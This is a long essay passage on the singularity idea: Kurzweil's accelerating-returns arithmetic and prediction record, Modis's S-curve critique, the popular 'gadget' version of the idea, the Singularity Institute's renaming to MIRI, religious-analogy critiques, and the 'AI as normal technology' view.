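He used the curve to estimate when computers would have enough hardware for human-level intelligence. He calculated the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 20 million billion calculations per second. He projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and as much as all human brains combined around 2049. He thought errors in the estimate would matter little, because even if the brain were a thousand times more complex,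 the date would be only about nine years later.

Kurzweil has since described the chart differently. In an interview for Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he called it "an absolutely straight line". He said a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and 135 billion in the latest case, which works out at one doubling about every year and a half. That growth is still extraordinary, but a straight line means the doubling time has not been getting shorter.

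The latest figure also comes to 135 trillion calculations per second for $1,000, about 150 times less than he had forecast for 2023. The comparison may be unfair because the forecast counted simple neural-network operations, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones, and he did not specify in the interview which kind he meant.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

According to Kurzweil, most people forecast badly because a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight, so they assume the pace of change they are used to will continue. He illustrates this mistake with stories about a chessboard and a lily pond. He predicts that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000.

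The figure assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade. The total depends on which rate is applied to each decade.

| Method of counting | First 25 years after 2000 | 21st century | 20th century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decade at its starting rate | 50 years | 10,230 years | 10 years |
| Continuous doubling | 67 years | 14,760 years | 14 years |
| Each decade at its final rate | 100 years | 20,460 years | 20 years |

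Kurzweil's published figures match the bottom row. For the twenty-first century, the sum is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. This overstates the total because it applies each decade's final rate to the whole decade. Continuous doubling gives about 14,760 years. His claim that the twenty-first century will bring roughly a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth depends entirely on the ten-year doubling time, not on the method, because the ratio is 1,024 in every row.

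Kurzweil also wrote that the first 20 years' worth of progress after 2000 would take 14 years and the next 20 years' worth only seven. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess supposes that the intervals keep shrinking like this and concludes that the reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd". If each interval were half the last, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. If the rate of progress instead doubled every decade, the intervals would shrink more and more gradually and their total would have no limit, so progress would never become infinite.

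Defining a "year of progress" is a harder problem. Kurzweil bases the rate on how long paradigm shifts take, so a year of progress is the share of a paradigm shift that happened in 2000. The unit has meaning only if people can agree on what counts as a paradigm shift and treat a shift in farming as equal to one in computing.

Kurzweil's figures also fit together badly. He writes that a paradigm shift took a century or two by AD 1000 and only a few years by 2001. That is about five or six halvings. At his rate of one halving per decade, they would all have happened in the last 60 years of the millennium, with no acceleration in the 900 years before. Yet he thinks the nineteenth century brought more change than the nine centuries before it. He allows that the doubling time used to be longer, which removes the contradiction. But then the ten-year doubling time describes a few recent decades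 at most, and he extends it over a hundred years.

Someone who measured progress by daily life might find no recent acceleration. In an editorial for the magazine *Postscripts*, the science fiction writer Terry Bisson argued that the singularity had already happened. His mother's generation, he wrote, was born into a world of firelight and horses and died in one linked by electronics, whereas his own would die in the world it was born into. Bisson's measure is no more objective than Kurzweil's, but it places people today after the singularity rather than before it.

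### Merger with machines

Kurzweil considers the objection that change must eventually stop accelerating because people will be unable to keep up with it. He agrees that unaided people could not keep up, but he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. They would do a thousand years of thinking in one year, and would use some of it to make themselves even more intelligent.

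Kurzweil's acceleration therefore depends on greater intelligence. Without it, his curve would flatten for much the same reason that Vinge expected progress to level off in a world with only human designers. Kurzweil even says the "most important implication" of the singularity is that technology will match and then far exceed the best human traits. But he expects greater intelligence to continue the old pattern of progress, whereas Vinge expected it to end that pattern.

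He fits both into a history of the universe in six epochs. In the first four, information is held in atoms, then DNA, then brains, and then the designs of machines. Each epoch builds on the methods of the one before. In the fifth, human intelligence merges with technology, and the singularity begins. In the sixth, the resulting intelligence spreads from Earth and uses much of the universe's matter and energy for computing.

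The merger would depend on nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, which Kurzweil expected to be practical by around 2030. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries, communicate with neurons and connect the brain to outside computers. The biological part of a person's mind would stay about the same size while the artificial part doubled in power every year. Even if the artificial part began with a thousandth of the biological part's capacity, it would catch up in ten years and be a thousand times more powerful after twenty.

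If people merge with the new intelligence, the question of succession appears to go away, because humanity, in an altered form, is still the most capable intelligence on Earth. Kurzweil writes that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". His reasons are that people will extend their own minds and that even separate machines will derive from human civilisation.

The argument from origins would apply to any AI that people built, including one that ignored their wishes. People could call such a machine human and still have no say in what happened. The argument from extended minds is stronger, but it covers only those who choose to merge with machines. Kurzweil expects the new intelligences to look after everyone else with a trivial part of their power and to seem like devoted servants.

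It is also unclear whether a person would survive the change. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil imagines surgeons replacing his brain bit by bit with artificial parts. At every step, he and his friends agree that he is the same man. But the result is the same as if someone had scanned his brain, built a copy and destroyed the original. He does not think the copy would be him. He adds that the body constantly replaces its particles anyway, and leaves the puzzle unsolved.

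Kurzweil expects AI to match people by 2029 and dates the singularity to 2045. He has written that a computer with human-level intelligence "will necessarily soar past it". Separate machines could therefore be ahead of people for years before the merger was far advanced, and whether they replace people as the leading intelligence might be settled during that time.

Kurzweil kept both dates in 2024. He told Science Friday that the singularity basically means people will be able to think with the cloud as well as with their own brains. But in an interview for BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he called 2045 the point "where we no longer have control of AI". The same article reports that he still expects people to merge with AI, so it is unclear who would lose control of what. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil* quotes remarks from 2026 in which he repeated the 2029 date and said of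 AI, "We're going to merge with it."

### The choice of milestones

Kurzweil's case for acceleration before the twentieth century relies on lists of major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. For each event, he plotted how long ago it happened against the time until the next one. When both axes are logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line. To show that he had not chosen the events to fit, he combined 15 lists by different people and found the same trend with more scatter.

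The physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled the data, thought Kurzweil had misused it. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) explains that the lists were not independent. A Nobel laureate had supplied one list without dates, and Modis added the dates himself. Another consisted of Modis's own guesses. A third came from a biology professor's class assignment on the internet. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth list, an average of thirteen of the others.

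Kurzweil answers the charge that the events were chosen selectively by arguing that disagreements between list-makers only add noise. That is true of errors that differ from person to person, but not of a bias that all the list-makers share. People know more about the recent past and tend to include more events from it, so events would seem to cluster near the present on almost anyone's list.

Modis accepts that change has accelerated, but thinks that the acceleration is ending. The latest version of his list appears in Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*. It has 14 milestones, beginning with the control of fire. These are the last six:

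| Milestone | Date used | Years to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing, scientific method | 1513 | 287 |
| Industrial revolution | 1800 | 103 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1903 | 46 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 |
| AI, big data, social media | 2023 | about 27 (forecast) |

Modis assumes that all milestones are equally important, so a shorter gap between them means a faster rise in complexity. He fits the results to a bell-shaped curve and finds that it peaks about now. He expects the next cluster of milestones around 2050, perhaps in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, and thinks it will have less effect than AI.

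Modis's evidence has weaknesses much like Kurzweil's. He admits that the choice of milestones is subjective. He supports his curve partly with a high R², a measure of how closely a curve matches data, though he criticised Kurzweil in 2006 for relying on the same statistic. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that Modis's earlier milestone series fits either the first half of an S-curve or a run of events that ends in a singularity.

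Modis tried to test the two patterns in an update to the 2002 article *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. He writes that exponential growth would have produced milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that he saw none. His own curve put the next one around 2033. He has since counted AI as a milestone of 2023, 15 years after the first exponential date and ten years before his own. Someone who regards the smartphone as a milestone could say that the exponential forecast got 2008 right.

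Modis (2012) proposed another test in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. If the exponential pattern held, he wrote, 2025 alone would bring more milestones than the whole twentieth century. That plainly did not happen, but Kurzweil's doubling of the rate of progress every ten years never implied that it would. At that rate, no single year would bring as much progress as the twentieth century until about 2040.

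Weighting all milestones equally also favors the view that the singularity is a run of new technologies rather than a new leading intelligence. Modis counts AI as one milestone, as he does the printing press. If AI took over the design of later technologies, it would determine how quickly they arrived, and a method that weights every milestone equally could not show this in advance.

### S-curves

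Modis also argues that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever. Growth usually depends both on how much has already happened and on how much room is left, so Modis regards an exponential trend as the early stage of an S-curve.

He is especially critical of Kurzweil's claim that technology has reached the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes explosive. An exponential curve has no knee, since its steep part moves whenever someone rescales the chart. Kurzweil placed the early 2000s near the knee. In a later talk, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil: 2022-2025 Updates*, he again said, "We're at the knee of the curve".

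Kurzweil agrees that each paradigm follows an S-curve, but thinks a succession of them can add up to continued exponential growth. Modis replies that the smaller curves fit inside a larger S-curve that also levels off. Kurzweil accepts that there is a limit, because matter and energy can support only so much computing, but he disagrees with Modis about how high it is and thinks it is more than a century away.

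In 2006, Modis calculated that computers could never exceed 10²⁵ operations per second, while Kurzweil expected 10⁵⁰ or more. Modis looked at cases such as world population and American oil production, judged where each had seemed to become explosive (the "knee" of the curve), and found that the remaining growth was always less than a hundredfold. He then applied this limit to computing. But he had just argued that the location of the knee is a matter of opinion, so it is a poor basis for estimating how fast computers can become.

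Forecasts of when a curve will level off also have a poor record. In a LessWrong forum discussion, *All exponentials are eventually s-curves*, one contributor reports that such forecasts are "usually really far off". Some of Modis's forecasts were far off too. In 2012, he wrote that internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States at 72% of the population, and that in most of the world outside America and Europe it would stop for the time being at 33%. Both figures are now far higher. He also used American oil production as a model S-curve, but shale drilling soon pushed production past its old peak. This fits Kurzweil's account, in which a new method can start a new curve, but his law does not guarantee that a new method will be ready when the old one runs out.

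### Whether computing stands for all technology

Airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, although their onboard computers are much better. Kurzweil says that his law applies to all technology, but that he can measure it precisely only in information technology. Most of his other examples, such as computer memory, communications and DNA sequencing, also come from information technology.

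In 2001, he made the broader claim that American productivity, or output per worker, was entering the explosive part of its curve. It had grown by 1.6% a year until 1994 and 2.4% a year after that, and at a rate of 5.3% in one quarter of 2000. But productivity growth slowed from the mid-2000s, while computing continued to improve rapidly.

Kurzweil argued that the statistics leave out improvements in quality, such as safer cars and more effective drugs. They probably do, but this would hide an acceleration only if the statistics left out more each year.

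His other reply is that fields such as medicine speed up when researchers can move their work onto computers. In 2024, he cited Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, designed in two days, and the AI system AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of 200 million proteins. But the vaccine then needed most of a year of testing in people, so the whole process sped up much less than the computing stage did.

### How the dated predictions turned out

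Kurzweil gives dates for his predictions, which lets other people check them. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, organised the most careful checks. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to rate 172 predictions for 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* on a scale from true to false. In 2020, he did the same with 105 predictions for 2019 from the same book.

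| Assessors | Predictions for | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Volunteers from the website Youtopia | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | about 24% | about 65% |

Kurzweil rated himself much more highly, counting 102 of 108 predictions as correct in one assessment and 127 of 147 (86%) in another. His associate Peter Diamandis still used the 86% figure in the headline of *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future* (2026). Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance for such specific claims, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself.

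The percentages do not account for difficulty. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was. One of the earlier assessors noted, for example, that Kurzweil was wrong that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel by 2009, but gained a separate point for saying that local roads would still be conventional. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* argues that his clearest successes are often unoriginal and that many other predictions have too many loopholes to test.

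His predictions about products did especially badly. For 2019, he expected phone calls with three-dimensional images projected through glasses and lenses, and convincing virtual touch over the whole body. All the volunteers who assessed these predictions judged them false. He also expected circuits made of carbon nanotubes, but manufacturers still used silicon. According to the blog post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), his forecast for the power of an affordable computer was about 1,000 times too high.

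Kurzweil did better at predicting what machines would be able to do. In the 1980s, he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. In 2020, a commenter on Armstrong's results noted that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had forecast software, such as speech recognition and translation, much better, though sometimes a few years early. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that computers would read and understand text by the century's second decade, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. By the end of that decade, developers were training large language models on much of the internet.

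He was less accurate about how this would happen. He thought the most promising route was to scan the brain and copy its methods, and in 2005 he expected researchers to understand how all its regions work within two decades. They still do not, and language models learned mainly from text instead. His forecast that AI will match people by 2029 seemed extreme when he made it in 1999. He recalls that experts at a Stanford conference thought it would take about a hundred years. By 2024, he was calling 2029 a cautious estimate.

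## How the singularity became a story about gadgets

Kurzweil's dated predictions were easy to separate from the argument behind them, and many journalists reported the dates without most of the argument. By about 2010, the singularity in popular accounts was largely a list of expected advances, such as robots, virtual reality, tiny machines in the bloodstream and very long lives. Few thinkers defend this consumer version as a theory, because it does not explain why these advances should arrive together or which would amount to a break in history. But it influenced what critics attacked and helps explain what happened to the organisations with "singularity" in their names.

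### What Kurzweil's writing supplied

MIT Libraries (2011) introduced *The Singularity Is Near* to general readers by quoting the claim about 20,000 years of progress and picking out two dates, 2029 for reverse engineering the brain and 2045 for the singularity. Readers can remember a date, and check it later, without following Good's argument. Kurzweil's predictions were still circulating in 2017, when *Ireland 2040 Submission from Gerard Corcoran* (Corcoran, 2017) answered an Irish government consultation on national planning with a link to a "visual timeline" of them.

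Kurzweil also explained computing by comparing it with ordinary goods. In the mid-1990s, he wrote in *Turing's Prophecy* that computer memory had become about 100 million times more powerful for the same cost since 1948, and that a car that had improved as much would cost a hundredth of a cent and go faster than light. He seems to have counted the gain twice. An improvement of that size would cut the price of a $10,000 car to a hundredth of a cent or make a car of the same price faster than light, but not both.

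Kurzweil's wish to live longer gave journalists more material. Lev Grossman reported in TIME (2011) that Kurzweil took up to 200 pills and supplements a day and had co-written two books on life extension. He aimed to stay alive until the singularity, when superintelligent machines with advanced nanotechnology could deal with ageing. Readers can picture a man with 200 pills much more easily than a mind better than their own, but in Kurzweil's plan the greater intelligence comes first and makes the long life possible.

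### From an argument to a list

In *Machine Intelligence*, Myers (2009) reported for *Forbes* on that year's Singularity Summit, an annual conference in the United States. More than 800 people attended, and a weekend ticket cost $498. The speakers included Kurzweil, Chalmers and Aubrey de Grey, who researches ways to repair the damage of ageing. Myers defined the singularity as the point when technology progresses so fast that machine intelligence merges with human intelligence and surpasses it. This definition combines most of the meanings that others had tried to separate.

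In June 2010, *The New York Times* published a long article on Kurzweil and his circle, "Merely Human? That's So Yesterday." Reason's *The Singularity Goes Mainstream* reprinted a passage about Andrew Hessel, a former research manager at the biotechnology company Amgen, who looked forward to hybrid pets made from parts of different animals, plants that grow into tables and chairs, and meat from factories. Human biologists could produce all of these without the help of a greater intelligence. A writer for The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, found the article credulous and agreed with the science journalist John Horgan, who had called it an "enormous puff piece".

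Grossman's *TIME* article was more careful. He quoted Good's argument, though without the condition that the machine be docile, and explained that computers would improve faster once they took over their own development. But as Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* noted, every edition of the magazine that week had the cover line "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". The Next Web's *The Singularity hits mainstream, but what more have we learned?* (2011) quoted a definition from *TIME* that was about very rapid technological change.

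The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* then cut Grossman's article down to five predictions: computers that think like people by the end of the 2020s, the singularity in 2045, functional immortality, the return of the dead, and the conquest of the universe. It dropped Good's argument, and although machine intelligence was still first on the list, a reader would hardly have guessed that the other predictions were supposed to depend on it.

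Some novelists treated the idea similarly. Canavan (2008) quotes the science fiction writer Charles Stross, who complained that other writers had misunderstood Vinge and used the singularity as "a substitute for magic pixie dust". Critics, too, often responded to the predicted technologies as a group. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed nanobots, superintelligent AI, uploaded brains and eternal life. He thought people might have all of them in a century, but he considered this less likely than enthusiasts did and saw it as no reason to neglect war, poverty or disease.

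The closest thing to a defence of the consumer version may be a reader's comment under the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's article *Singular Simplicity* (2008). The reader argued that the pocket calculator, the web, plastics, new clothing materials and the glue on nappies had each caused a singularity, because nobody could have foreseen what followed. By that standard, singularities happen every few years and the word is not much use. Philosophers were discussing a different subject. Awret, who introduced the published commentaries on Chalmers's paper, describes a debate about how likely the singularity is, how people should handle it, and what place they would have afterwards.

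### The institute, the summit and the university

Some people who expected a greater intelligence had meanwhile formed a movement. The word "Singularitarian" appeared in 1991 and at first meant anyone who believed in the singularity. In 2000, Yudkowsky wrote a set of principles for people who wanted to bring the singularity about, describing it as a secular event that would benefit the world. He also co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence that year. At first he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, but within eight months he had begun to worry that a very intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned to the problem of how to make it benevolent.

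In 2005, Kurzweil redefined a singularitarian as someone who understood the singularity and had "reflected on its implications for his or her own life". Under this definition, a singularitarian could try to stay healthy until 2045 without doing the work Yudkowsky expected. In 2011, Grossman described a small, intense subculture whose members believed that technology shapes history and did not mind sounding ridiculous. He said many of them were not followers of Kurzweil.

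In 2009, Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, founder of the X Prize Foundation, which runs technology competitions, opened Singularity University at a NASA research centre in California to teach graduate students and executives. Its chief executive, Salim Ismail, thought the *New York Times* article gave a misleading picture of its work. In *The New York Times explained*, Ismail (2010) described its aim as "to leverage accelerating technologies to address global issues". The ten-week summer programme began with home energy, clean water, food and waste. Students then surveyed new technologies, including their risks, and worked in teams on products and services. Ismail used the word "singularity" only in the university's name, and someone could have taught the whole programme without believing that a greater-than-human mind would ever exist.

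By 2010, the Singularity Institute's Singularity Summit had expanded well beyond AI. Grossman found a specialist in wearable computers, an expert on the intelligence of grey parrots and people promoting floating cities there. Life extension was the most discussed topic after AI. The institute was also describing itself more broadly. In December 2012, the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA circulated a notice for a talk by visitors from the institute, which called itself a networking centre for people "involved in emerging technologies".

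On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit, along with the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org. It planned to organise the conference around its own eight subjects, which ranged from energy to design. AI, the Summit's original focus, would share one of the eight with robotics. The university credited the institute with starting the Summit in one part of the press release, and Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel in another. Both accounts may be true, if Kurzweil and Thiel helped the institute to start it.

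Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, said in the press release that "the meaning of the word 'Singularity' has broadened" since 2000, when the institute began to study self-improving AI. The institute had taken its name from the narrow meaning and was now selling that name to a university that taught the broad one.

Muehlhauser gave supporters a more practical explanation in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). He wrote that the organisation had spent 12 years mostly building a movement, and had succeeded "Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Most of the money from the sale would go into a separate fund for a team working on Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are safe for people.

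The sale required the institute to choose a new name, and on 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. MIRI (2013) attributed the change to "brand confusion" with the university. In its market research, scientists had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", so the institute chose a general one. Its mission was still "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". MIRI did not cite the popular image of the singularity as a reason for the change, though that image may have helped make the old name awkward.

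Others were blunter about the word. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* wrote that it "has pretty much lost its meaning". In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with Horgan, Yudkowsky called it a "suitcase word" packed with too many incompatible meanings and said he had stopped using it. The university kept the word and reached a larger audience. When Singularity University (2019) bought the media company Futurism, which had 10 million readers and viewers, it described its mission as helping leaders apply "exponential technologies".

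### Jetpacks and domed cities

In June 2008, the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity. *Waiting for the Rapture*, the report's introduction, criticized the "drumbeat of respectful and essentially credulous articles" in the science press. The contributors included Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, who saw no reason to expect a singularity. He argued that being able to imagine a future is not evidence that it is likely, or even possible. The futurists of his childhood had promised domed cities, commuting by jetpack, underwater cities, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars, none of which had arrived. He added that raw processing power does not solve problems by magic.

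Pinker's list was familiar. At the end of that year, Edge's *Leading thinkers predict technologies that will turn the world upside-down* (2008) opened with flying cars, jetpacks and holidays on the moon as proof that futurologists usually fail. After wireless interference ruined a demonstration of tiny robots, Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, joked in *In the Year 9595* (2012) that the singularity was ten years away "and always will be".

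The absence of predicted products is good evidence against forecasts of those products, but much weaker evidence against a forecast about minds. Engineers could build a jetpack in the 1960s, but it flew for less than half a minute, and few commuters would have wanted one. A domed city would be expensive and would solve a problem that most cities do not have. These failures show that people rarely build everything they can imagine, but not whether a machine could become better than people at designing machines, or what it would do next. Pinker himself does not doubt that machines can be intelligent. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he calls AI "an existence proof of one of the great ideas in human history".

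In his own contribution to the special report, Vinge instead compared the singularity to the rise of humans among the animals. According to Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity*, he thought this was the last event on the same scale, because early humans could change things far faster than other species. Someone who accepts this comparison will have little interest in gadgets such as jetpacks. However, it is a single case, and Vinge still had to assume that machines would be to humans roughly what humans are to other animals.

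Nordmann, who teaches the philosophy and history of science at Darmstadt, criticized the reasoning behind both kinds of forecast. He doubted that technology was accelerating, since he thought his grandmother had seen more change than he had. Even if it was, he wrote, predictions of a singularity were based on a simple-minded extension of an existing pattern. Moore's law held partly because chip makers adopted it as a target and spent heavily to meet it. Believers in the singularity extended it past the point where the industry expected trouble, then applied it to biology, nanotechnology and the study of the mind.

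Nordmann's best example is the direct link between brains and computers. In 2002, people could send a computer 2 bits a minute by thought, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. An exponential curve through those two points would have passed the speed of speech by about 2013 and reached more than a million bits a minute by 2020. Nordmann objected that the real limit was the great concentration needed to send each bit, which extending the curve would not change. In 2023, two research teams reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute. That is at most half the speed of conversation, so the forecast was too early, but the goal was less fanciful than Nordmann suggested.

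A reader replied under Nordmann's article that a history of accelerating technology would support the case for a singularity but was not necessary for one. The important question, according to the reader, was whether anyone could build an AI that improves itself. Yudkowsky, a leading believer in the singularity, did not rely on acceleration either. He told Horgan in an interview that he thought the changes between 1930 and 1970 had been bigger than those between 1970 and 2010, and that no graph could date the arrival of self-improving AI.

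Nordmann's criticism therefore undermines any date extrapolated from a curve, including Vinge's. It weakens Good's argument less, because that argument does not depend on a date. But Good's argument also relies on extrapolation, because nobody has observed how the ability to design minds grows beyond the human level.

The two kinds of forecast have also fared differently since 2008. Commuters still have no jetpacks. In 2011, Grossman illustrated the limits of AI by writing that programs "don't make conversation at parties", but hundreds of millions of people now converse with them.

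### The rapture of the nerds

Critics who found the forecasts baseless often explained belief in them as a kind of religion. Many evangelical Christians believe that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven in an event called the Rapture. SF Encyclopedia credits the phrase "the Rapture for nerds" to a character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*. Horgan repeated it in the 2008 special report, where he called the singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one. He thought engineers and scientists should work on problems such as war, poverty and climate change instead.

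The charge rests largely on timing. IEEE Spectrum's introduction pointed to forecasters who expect fabulous advances just soon enough to save their own lives. Shermer was suspicious of any prophet who expects the biggest event in history within his own lifetime, and wished that one of them would predict it for 2525 or 7510. Kurzweil fits the description, since he expects the singularity in 2045, when he will be 97, and hopes to live to see it.

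Kaj Sotala and Stuart Armstrong, who later organised the checks of Kurzweil's predictions, tested the suspicion on 95 forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. The Singularity Institute reported in its newsletter that the dates did not cluster around the end of the forecasters' expected lives. Many forecasts put the date 15 to 25 years ahead, whether made in the 1950s or the 2000s, which is close to Shermer's joke. But the institute later warned that the findings depended on an error in the data, so they are weak evidence either way.

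Yudkowsky answered Horgan that nobody can "forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". Some people will be escapist whether or not machines can improve themselves, so finding escapists among the believers is little evidence about the machines. He compared the problem to a child's fear of goblins in the closet. The way to find out is to look, not to decide that only foolish people believe in goblins. In *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, the pseudonymous writer Singularity Utopia (2011) replied that the singularity was the opposite of religion, because it meant confidence in human abilities rather than in supernatural powers.

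The religion scholar Robert Geraci looked more closely at the resemblance in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. He argued that popular science writers such as Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec repeat the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing by describing a flawed present, an imminent transformation, and a purified life in new bodies. The pattern fits uploading and immortality best. Good's argument does not involve new bodies, and IEEE Spectrum conceded that some versions of the singularity leave out eternal life. Even so, writers concerned mainly with greater intelligence have used religious language, as in the *GOOD* magazine series' post on "Birthing Gods".

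Singler's *Left Behind* examines what happens to religion in stories about the singularity, using Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross's novel *The Rapture of the Nerds* as an example. In some of these stories, people leave behind their bodies, prejudices and superstitions, and religion survives only as a vestige, parodied to warn present-day readers about the dangers they still face.

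## AI as a technology that spreads slowly

Someone can think AI is extremely important without expecting either kind of singularity. On the normal-technology view, AI is a powerful general-purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy, and people and institutions set the pace of its effects. The name comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so a normal technology can still be a major one. They use the word to reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species.

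Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, but they do not expect it to stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed many people, because they had predicted that "impacts will be slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". Neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough is therefore evidence of whether they are right. They don't need to revise their view with each new model, but this also means that better AI models alone can hardly ever prove it wrong.

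### Invention, application and diffusion

The argument divides the path from a new method to a changed society into stages. In a World Bank talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gave an example, a speed limit and a way of measuring progress for each stage. Diffusion covers the last two rows.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention: researchers find new methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas | Benchmarks |
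| Application: developers turn methods into products | An AI code editor | A product has to work reliably, not just in a demonstration | Studies of how much it helps users |
| Early adoption: people start using the products | Individuals making simple apps | Users have to learn, and risky uses need safety checks | Surveys |
| Adaptation: organisations, laws and habits change | Products tailored to each person | Many people have to change together | Economic statistics |

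Each stage involves different people and different obstacles. An AI company can train a model in months and release it as soon as it is ready. But as Narayanan points out, a model that passes the bar exam cannot yet do a lawyer's job, because the job involves more than answering exam questions. Even with a better model, developers have to build a tool that lawyers can rely on, lawyers have to learn when to trust it, and courts have to decide what they will accept. Some institutions barely change even when the drawbacks of not changing are obvious. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology.

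Narayanan also cites radiology. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the work within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. He does not attribute the growth to some ability that radiologists have and AI lacks.

Slow adoption can also slow invention. Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which requires people to use it in real settings. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory. Good's argument relies on machines improving machines, while Narayanan and Kapoor argue that improvement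 requires feedback from customers, accidents and regulators. Their argument fits driving better than mathematics, where a program can check its own work without outside feedback.

Narayanan and Kapoor are not impressed by reports of record-breaking adoption, because they distinguish access to a technology from its diffusion. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently had only 200 million a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. According to Narayanan's slides, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it. He estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that people got about 25% more done while using AI.

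These figures date from 2025 or earlier, and people use AI much more now. By the same calculation, productivity would rise by 12.5% if people used AI for half of their working hours with the same benefit. That would be a large gain, but spread over ten years it would add only about 1.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

### Electricity in factories

Electricity is the standard example of slow adaptation. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet according to History News Network, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making businesses more efficient.

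A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove all the machines through belts. Owners stacked the floors around it and put certain machines close to it, even if the work then had to take a roundabout route. When they first bought electric dynamos, they replaced the steam engine with one but kept the building and the belts, and productivity barely improved.

The large gains came when each machine got its own small electric motor. Owners could then spread a factory over a single floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work. This required new buildings, new routines and workers with different training. Narayanan and Kapoor put the delay at about forty years. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam also came late, after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Until then, the industries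 that used steam were too small a part of the economy to make much difference.

A post on the LessWrong forum, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this does not make AI a continuation of past technologies. The electricity example suggests one possible difference. Engineers had to find a better factory layout by experiment, and their thinking took up part of the forty years. A sufficiently capable AI might do that thinking itself in days, though factories would still take time to build and owners would still have to be willing to abandon ones that worked.

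### The 2026 restatement

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on 10 November, when they announced a research organisation called STABL. They sort attitudes to AI by whether a person takes seriously its power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks in its way. In their view, many heads of AI companies see the power and ignore the bottlenecks, and so do some of the industry's strongest critics. Others see the bottlenecks but want to preserve existing professions and rules. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both the power and the bottlenecks seriously.

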